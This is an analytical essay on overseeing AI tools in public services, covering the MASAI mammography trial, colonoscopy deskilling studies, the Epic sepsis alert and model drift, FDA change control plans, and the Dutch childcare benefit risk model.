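The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The final rates come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, and the counts behind them come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.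 The figures for readings, detected cancers and false alarms come from Hernström's earlier analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
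| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, among the first 80,000 women alone, using AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

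Gommers and colleagues call the interval cancer rate "non-inferior", a weaker claim than it may sound. When designing the trial, the researchers weighed interval cancers against workload and decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The trial's best estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its test narrowly, because the upper end of that interval is just below the 20% limit.

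This result supports the conclusion that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be more than slightly worse than two readers on this measure. It doesn't show that AI-supported reading is better, because the interval includes no difference. An increase of 18% would mean about 17 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. Whether 48,000 fewer readings would justify that increase is a value judgement, which the researchers made when they chose the margin. Lund University headlined its account "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower in the AI group, but it has not been established that the AI caused the difference. The AI group also had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present those differences only descriptively.

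The evidence that the AI group's readers found more cancers is much stronger. They found 29% more, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%, and recalled hardly any more healthy women. The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of this difference. Screening in the AI group presumably also found some cancers that would have come to light later in the control group, perhaps at the next screening, and it may have found others that would never have troubled the women who had them. Finding the second kind is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment,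 but both kinds raise sensitivity.

Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and both groups had the same number of lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help to show whether the AI group's extra cancers were dangerous ones found early. If they were, fewer cancers should turn up in that group next time.

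### What the radiologists contributed

The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. It gave its highest score to 7.2% of mammograms, but they recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group. Even in the "extra high risk" category, where they had instructions to recall unless the alarm was obviously false, they recalled only 38.9% of the women. Lång and colleagues report that among the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 mammograms in that category. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have sent another 301 women for tests, most of them probably healthy.

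So human judgement kept false alarms down. The trial can't show how much that judgement helped detect cancer, because no group had AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at detecting cancer. In *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers told The ASCO Post that MASAI does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

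The trial also cannot separate the effect of the routing from the effects of the marks and the displayed score, because the AI group had all three. Removing second readers would not by itself find more cancers, so the extra detection probably came from the marks, the scores or both. Most of the reduction in reading work came from the routing. A hospital that adopted the routing without the marks would be using a procedure that MASAI did not test.

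The trial took place in one country with unusually low recall rates, at a single reading centre, with one brand of mammography machine and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and nobody with less than two years' experience could be the only reader of a mammogram, so a clinic with novice readers can't assume the same results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection was also higher with AI in two other countries. It rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark's national programme, and in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the clinics could explain part of the gain. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening.

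### When a second reader is worth having

The reasoning behind this kind of routing fits in one line. Suppose that a mammogram has a chance *p* of showing a cancer. If there is one, the second reader has a chance *d* of finding it when the first reader would have missed it. Let *V* be the value of finding one more cancer, expressed as the number of readings that the programme would be willing to pay for it. A second reading then brings an expected gain of *p* × *d* × *V*, and it costs one reading. So the programme should add a second reader when

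*p* × *d* × *V* > 1

In an example with invented numbers, *d* is 10% and *V* is 1,000 readings. For a mammogram with a low score and a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000, the gain is 0.0002 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.02 readings, a fiftieth of the one reading used. For a mammogram with a high score and a risk of 7%, the gain is 0.07 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 7 readings, seven times the one used. The break-even risk is 1%.

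The risks in this example are close to the real ones. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that radiologists detected 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, 4.7 per 1,000 with scores of 8 or 9, and 72.3 per 1,000 with a score of 10. The decision is easy for the lowest and highest groups but harder for scores of 8 and 9. With the invented values of *d* and *V*, the benefit of a second reading for those scores is worth only 0.47 of the work it takes, but the reading would be worth doing if the programme valued finding a cancer at more than about 2,100 readings.

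Some programmes seem to value finding a cancer that highly. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,270 second readings. A programme that gives every woman two readers therefore acts as if finding a cancer were worth at least that many readings. By that standard, women with scores of 8 or 9 would just qualify for a second reader. However, the AI's marks may also help the first reader, leaving less for a second reader to find, and nobody has measured *d* for readers who have the marks. In any case, the choice of cut-off depends on what finding a cancer is worth, which improving the AI cannot settle.

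The rule also leaves out false alarms. A second reader may recall healthy women, and low-score mammograms include almost no cancers for her to find that would offset this harm. Counting false alarms would strengthen the case for a single reader at low scores and make little difference at high scores.

### How the rule fails

The programme infers *p* from the score, so the score has to be calibrated, meaning that the share of mammograms with a given score that show cancer must match the share the programme expects. Suppose the programme believes that 0.5% of mammograms scoring 9 show cancer, when the true figure is 2%. With *d* and *V* as before, the rule gives 0.5 and assigns one reader, when the correct figure is 2. Across 10,000 such mammograms, second readers would have found 20 more cancers, which the programme values at 20,000 readings, by doing 10,000 readings. If the programme instead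 overestimates *p*, it wastes readings on healthy women.

Calibration can fail when a product moves to a new place, and it can drift later even if it was right at the start. The scale in MASAI was supposed to put about a tenth of mammograms in each score group, but Hernström and colleagues report that only 7.2% scored 10. This did no obvious harm, because that group still contained most of the cancers. A programme can correct for scores that run too low by moving the cut-off, but only if the scores still rank mammograms correctly.

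A score that is right on average but wrong about one kind of tumour is a harder problem. If 10,000 low-score mammograms include two cancers, both of a type that the AI cannot recognise, the estimated risk of 2 in 10,000 is accurate, and the rule correctly assigns one reader to the group. But a woman with that type of tumour loses several protections at once: she gets only one reader, her images have no marks, and the reader has seen a low score that suggests there is nothing to find. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions strongly swayed even experienced radiologists.

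MASAI contains a hint of such a blind spot. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group (31 compared with 40), although they found more of almost every other kind. Hernström and colleagues note that these tumours can look subtle on a mammogram, and that a smaller Spanish study also found fewer of them with AI. The difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers get low scores, but an overall detection rate can still rise while one group of patients does worse.

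Interval cancers raise a similar concern. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies with the same version of the AI, only 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer scored 10. The trial's routing would send the other 55% to a single reader. A second reader could not have caught all of those cancers, since many interval cancers show no highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

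A programme could check a random sample of its single-read mammograms for years without learning whether the AI had a blind spot. About 49,000 women in the AI group had a single reader. A 2% sample would be roughly 980 mammograms, and at the detection rate for scores of 1 to 9 it would contain about one cancer, which the first reader would probably have found already. The programme has to follow women through cancer registries instead. This form of systemic oversight is slow. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Lång and colleagues also plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can test new versions of the software on cases whose outcomes they know. Such tests are much faster, but they can only reveal failures on the kinds of cases in the archive.

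### Whether long use wears away the reader's skill

The rule makes no allowance for changes in the readers' ability. Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. If that happens to radiologists, a programme that relies on one reader and an AI will lose some of its protection against the AI's mistakes. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance on the AI over time. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

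Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

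Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For comparison, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials put the gain from using AI at 8.1 points. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

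There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and the two groups differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60. The records also gave no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully account for changes in why patients came. The earlier period was mostly in autumn and the later one in winter, and the study had no comparison centre without AI to show whether detection dropped everywhere that season.

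The results also seem odd for a general loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which are the adenomas most likely to matter, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over decades. A change in habit seems more plausible to me. Doctors who get used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively on days when no box will appear. The result for the patient that day is the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

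A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists with*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but this last figure was no real improvement on the first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

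This weakens the case for deskilling but does not rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to what the Polish study reported. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones an inattentive doctor misses. And AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

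MASAI was not designed to measure lost skill, but its control group provides limited evidence about it. The same radiologists read for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read for. If working with AI had badly damaged their unaided reading, the control group's results should have been worse, which would also have made the AI look better by comparison. The control group's rate of 5.0 cancers per 1,000 was about the same as the programme's rate before the trial.

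Random assignment also meant that the radiologists kept practising without AI for about half of their sessions, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Routine use of AI would end that practice. A single reader working through mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 would also come across a detectable cancer only about once in 5,000 readings, or once in 100 hours at 50 readings an hour. Programmes could schedule some sessions without AI, but with so few cancers they would need tens of thousands of readings to notice anything less than a large decline in skill. Testing radiologists on a set of old mammograms with known cancers would reveal such a decline much sooner.

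## A hospital sepsis alert and the rules for updating medical software

MASAI tested one version of one program over 20 months. Hospitals often keep a program for much longer, while their patients, treatments and record systems change. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a program works, and whether it still works a few years later. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model before outside researchers had evaluated it properly, and a pandemic then changed the hospitals' mix of patients.

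### An alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment works best when it starts early, but at that stage it is often unclear whether a patient has sepsis.

Epic Systems sells patient record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that uses each patient's record to calculate a sepsis score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine, test or treat the patient.

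*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

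Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. The alert is most useful for patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. It identified 183 of them, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Drift is not the likely explanation. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic had developed the model on cases hospitals billed as sepsis and had treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis. He said the study and Epic defined sepsis and its timing differently, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

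In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 stays at Michigan to show how much the model's measured accuracy depended on when they stopped counting its scores. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had first ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

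The model used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from what clinicians already suspected, a problem called label leakage. Early scores are also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy. But only 5% of alerts at that stage were for patients with sepsis, and 4.9% of all patients had it, so staff could have done as well by picking patients at random.

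### Michigan switches the alert off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

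Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but this can explain only part of the rise. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so a higher share of them would have had alerts anyway. Yet even if none of the patients who left had alerts, the same 953 alerts among the remaining patients would have made the share only 14%.

It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. The count across 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy, and Wong and Cao's team point out that many of these patients were very ill. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 needed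 intensive care or died.

The published evidence therefore shows a heavier workload but does not show that accuracy fell. Switching the alert off still seems reasonable, because hospitals had built their responses to it around bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not suit patients with a new virus. The model had also missed two thirds of cases even before the pandemic. The nurses noticed the problem and the committee had the authority to stop the alerts for every patient at once, which made this a case of systemic oversight.

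### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis alert that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. These are Epic's figures, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

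The new version performed better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But when Wong and Currey's team set the threshold so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive many more false alerts. In the first hour of a visit, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give them a reliable score.

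In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They looked for drift week by week and found none, but followed the model for less than six months. Neither evaluation measured whether the alerts saved lives.

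### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians distinguish kinds of drift by what changes. Let *x* stand for the information a model uses, such as temperature and blood pressure, and *y* for whether the patient has sepsis.

In the first kind, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. This happens when a hospital cancels elective surgery and its average patient becomes older and sicker. The model may still be right about each patient, but it will give more high scores, and it may have to score kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

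A change in P(y) means that sepsis becomes rarer or more common, while patients with and without it each look the same as before. Better infection control on the wards could make it rarer, for example. The model then catches the same share of septic patients and wrongly flags the same share of the others, but the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis changes.

When P(y|x) changes, the same inputs imply a different risk. In Finlayson's example, a fever that suggested bacterial sepsis in 2019 could easily mean COVID-19 in 2020. Hospital policy can also change P(y|x). *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that learns to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a sign of sepsis. If the hospital tells doctors to order the test more often, the order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis, and the model becomes less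 accurate even though the patients are the same.

Several of these changes can happen together, as they probably did in 2020, and they are not fully separate even in theory. For instance, if sepsis becomes rarer, a given fever also becomes weaker evidence of it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Recalibrating the scores may be enough when only the share of cases has changed, but a model that has learned a relation that no longer holds must be retrained or switched off.

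### Why drift is hard to see from the bedside

A change in P(y) can make many more alerts false without any change in the model's sensitivity or specificity. The share of alerts that are true is

true share = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of patients with sepsis. Wong and Currey's team found a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 88% and sepsis in 6.4% of patients at Oregon Health & Science University. Suppose that sepsis there became half as common and everything else stayed the same.

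| Per 10,000 patients | Sepsis in 6.4% | Sepsis in 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 640 | 320 |
| True alerts | 384 | 192 |
| False alerts | 1,123 | 1,162 |
| All alerts | 1,507 | 1,354 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 25% | 14% |

After the change, staff have to look at seven patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, up from about four. If they take alerts less seriously as a result, they may miss some true ones.

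A nurse would struggle to notice this. If she responds to 20 alerts, she should expect about five true ones before the change and three after it. But even without the change, she would see three or fewer about one time in five by chance. She would learn even less from a single patient, because a false alert looks the same whether one in four alerts is true or one in seven. The hospital would have 1,354 alerts to examine. At the old rate, about 345 would be true, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30, so a count of 192 would be clear evidence of a change.

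To learn whether the alerts are right, however, the hospital has to match them with what happened to the patients. The total number of alerts in this example falls by 10%, which could look like an improvement to a committee that counted nothing else. In 2020 the total rose sharply, so people noticed, but they couldn't tell from the total whether the alerts were right.

Slow drift is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case and gave seven more false positives than in the earlier period. Doctors would be unlikely to remember the earlier error rates well enough to notice the difference, and many would not have worked there for the whole period.

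Clinicians can notice things that don't show up in aggregate figures. Finlayson and colleagues want them to report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, or when their work has changed in a way the model's developers could not have expected. They also want hospitals to reply to these reports, so that staff know someone has read them. A governance committee should monitor accuracy and look for changes that clinicians may never hear about. For example, a routine update to the record software can change how it defines a variable and so corrupt a model's inputs.

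### When an alert changes the outcomes

Alerts are hard to check against outcomes because clinicians act on them. Suppose 100 patients have an alert, and 25 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent organ damage in 10 of the 25, only 15 go on to meet the definition of sepsis. The share of alerts recorded as correct is then 15% instead of 25%, because the alerts led to treatment that worked.

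The error can also go the other way. Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and Currey's team used, counts a patient as septic if the organs are failing and a clinician suspects infection. In the records, suspicion means that a clinician ordered a culture, a laboratory test for microbes, and gave antibiotics. Suppose that the alert prompts these orders for 10 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. All 10 now count as septic, so 35% of the alerts are recorded as true. The same definition leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, which hides some of the model's worst misses.

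Wong and Currey's team acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results. It could also have favoured the new version in the comparison, because clinicians received its alerts while the old version ran silently. As reassurance, they note that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. But a stable rate is weak evidence, since prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel out. The results at Mass General Brigham are better evidence, because clinicians there never saw the scores. The AUROC there, on the same definition, was 0.89, within the range at the other four health systems.

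A hospital can run a silent test before using a model, but this becomes harder once staff depend on the alerts. Wong and Currey's team wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals were relying on them for patient care. A hospital could instead choose at random which patients' alerts clinicians see, then compare deaths in the two groups. That would measure whether the alert helps, but it would also mean withholding a warning that might save someone. This would be hard to justify unless there was real doubt about the alert's value.

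Feedback also makes retraining risky. If an alert leads clinicians to treat patients early and the patients recover, the records will contain many people with warning signs and good outcomes. A model retrained on those records may give the same signs a lower score, so the next patient who has them may get no alert.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. It has traditionally reviewed such software as a fixed product, and a significant change can require a new application. This protects patients from untested updates but makes it slow and expensive for a manufacturer to correct a model that has drifted.

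The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, issued in August 2025, covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the law.

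A plan has three parts. An imaginary plan for a sepsis alert shows what each one does.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. Here, it might be to retrain the model once a year on recent adult patients, with the same inputs and for the same purpose.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer might promise to test the new model on patients whom it kept out of the training data, and to release it only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated minimums.
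3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. Retraining might, for example, improve accuracy in large hospitals and reduce it in small ones, so the manufacturer might commit to checking each group separately.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the manufacturer retrained the program under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the first, on patients who were not in the training data. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

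*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists autonomous learning, new intended uses and unrestricted replacement of the model among the things a plan does not permit. If the maker of the imaginary sepsis alert wanted to use it to decide which patients can safely go home, that new use would fall outside the plan, however well the model performed, and the maker would have to go back to the FDA. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for changes that a provider defined in advance.

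The plan's main strength is that the manufacturer must choose the test before seeing the result, so it can't lower the standard for an update that turns out badly. But the test is reliable only if the outcomes in its data are accurate. If alerts have changed which patients count as septic, a retrained model could meet every target and still be worse at finding the patients who need help.

### Who watches after approval

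Most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one (16.7%). More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues later found that most manufacturers of AI devices still didn't use a plan, and called this a "missed opportunity".

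A manufacturer that never intends to change its software has nothing to put in a plan, so low use is not necessarily a sign of neglect. *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes a system for governing medical AI after approval, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models once they are on the market. A locked model stays identical to the one the FDA reviewed even as its patients change, which leaves it fully exposed to drift. A plan to fix drift helps only if someone detects it.

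The FDA's system for detecting when a model has become less accurate is weak. People report injuries, malfunctions and other adverse events to its database, but *AEGIS* points out that gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the database cannot capture it. The intensive-care model missed one more patient in every 100, but no single case would show that it had become worse, because doctors miss some cases of sepsis with any model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that the FDA's review before approval is stronger than its monitoring afterwards, and that this will matter more as devices become more adaptive.

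In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses plans for detecting drift and responding to safety problems once a device is in use. A draft can encourage manufacturers to monitor their products but doesn't require them to, so hospitals are still responsible for much of this work. Michigan had a committee that could act within weeks, but Wong and Currey's team note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without first checking them on their own patients. A hospital that skips this check has no baseline to compare later results with.

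Generative AI will make monitoring harder, because a device that writes free text can be wrong in many more ways than one that produces a score. One response is to have a second AI system check the first one's output. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after modifying a device, and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has not yet settled what evidence a manufacturer needs when an AI judge has selected the change to a device.

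## Officials who decide with a risk score, in the Netherlands and in Allegheny County

Two public agencies have used models to score cases that officials then decide. Unlike a nurse, who can examine the patient and move on after a false sepsis alert, an official with a flagged file has to decide something about a family, within limits set by the law and her agency. At the Dutch benefits agency, officials reviewed every application the model selected, and their reviews became part of a scandal in which the government has recognised more than 43,000 victims. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. When a fault made some of the scores wrong, they often decided as if they had seen the correct ones.

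### How the Dutch model picked applications

Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The benefits agency pays first and checks later, so it may ask for money back long after a family has spent it. Paying before checking also makes the system easy to abuse. In one case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The agency had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and this case led it to do so even more.

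In 2013 the agency's staff built a model to find applications for childcare and housing benefit that were likely to contain errors. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the agency ran it every month, just before paying out, until November 2019. The model scored each draft decision from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Each month staff reviewed by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

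The model was self-learning in the sense that the agency kept retraining it. Staff supplied thousands of applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect, and the model gave most weight to the characteristics that best separated the two groups. These included income, debts to the agency, having a partner, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Parents who paid only a small contribution of their own often got a higher score, because reviewers had found more errors in such applications. Over time, the examples came to include applications that the model itself had selected and some that staff had picked at random.

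Another characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, but never enough by itself to get an application selected. The agency removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019, by which time it predicted little.

Reviewers were a poor check on the model because their decisions became its training data. If they marked an application as incorrect because a document was missing, retraining could lead the model to give higher risk scores to the kinds of families whose documents go missing. The random samples would have reduced the model's tendency to find errors only among the kinds of applications it already flagged. But reviewers presumably judged the sampled applications by the same rules, so the samples could not correct a mistaken definition of an error.

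### What the reviewers knew and what they could do

The reviewers did not know the score or why the model had selected a case, according to both the ministry and the data protection authority. There may have been exceptions. The ministry admitted in a later letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), that a team screening for abuse had added the scores to its own assessments. That team could pass them to fraud investigators and to staff who did manual reviews.

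Withholding the score keeps a reviewer from deferring to it, but it also keeps her from noticing when the score rests on a misread fact or when the model repeatedly flags the same kind of family for a poor reason.

Reviewers checked each application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. During the review, new applicants waited for their money, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old amount without any increase they had requested. If a parent failed to send a document, or the agency failed to record it properly, the reviewer could wrongly cut the benefit. Until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law strictly, so a reviewer could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution.

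The agency later studied these reviews in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit, from more than 80,000 people. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate is far above the model's average score of 0.05, but it includes every reduction or stop that reviewers made under the strict rules, even those based on lost documents, so it does not show how many of these people had claimed money they were not entitled to.

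A person decided every case. Reviewers also left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 30% to 40% of cases, so they were not simply approving the model's suggestions.

### Harm from the rules and harm from the model

About 69,000 people had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. The government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and promised each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had asked for additional compensation for losses such as a house or a job. The government has reserved €11.7 billion for the whole operation, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. It hopes to finish by the end of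 2027, but the responsible minister warned that it would miss this target unless the work sped up (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*).

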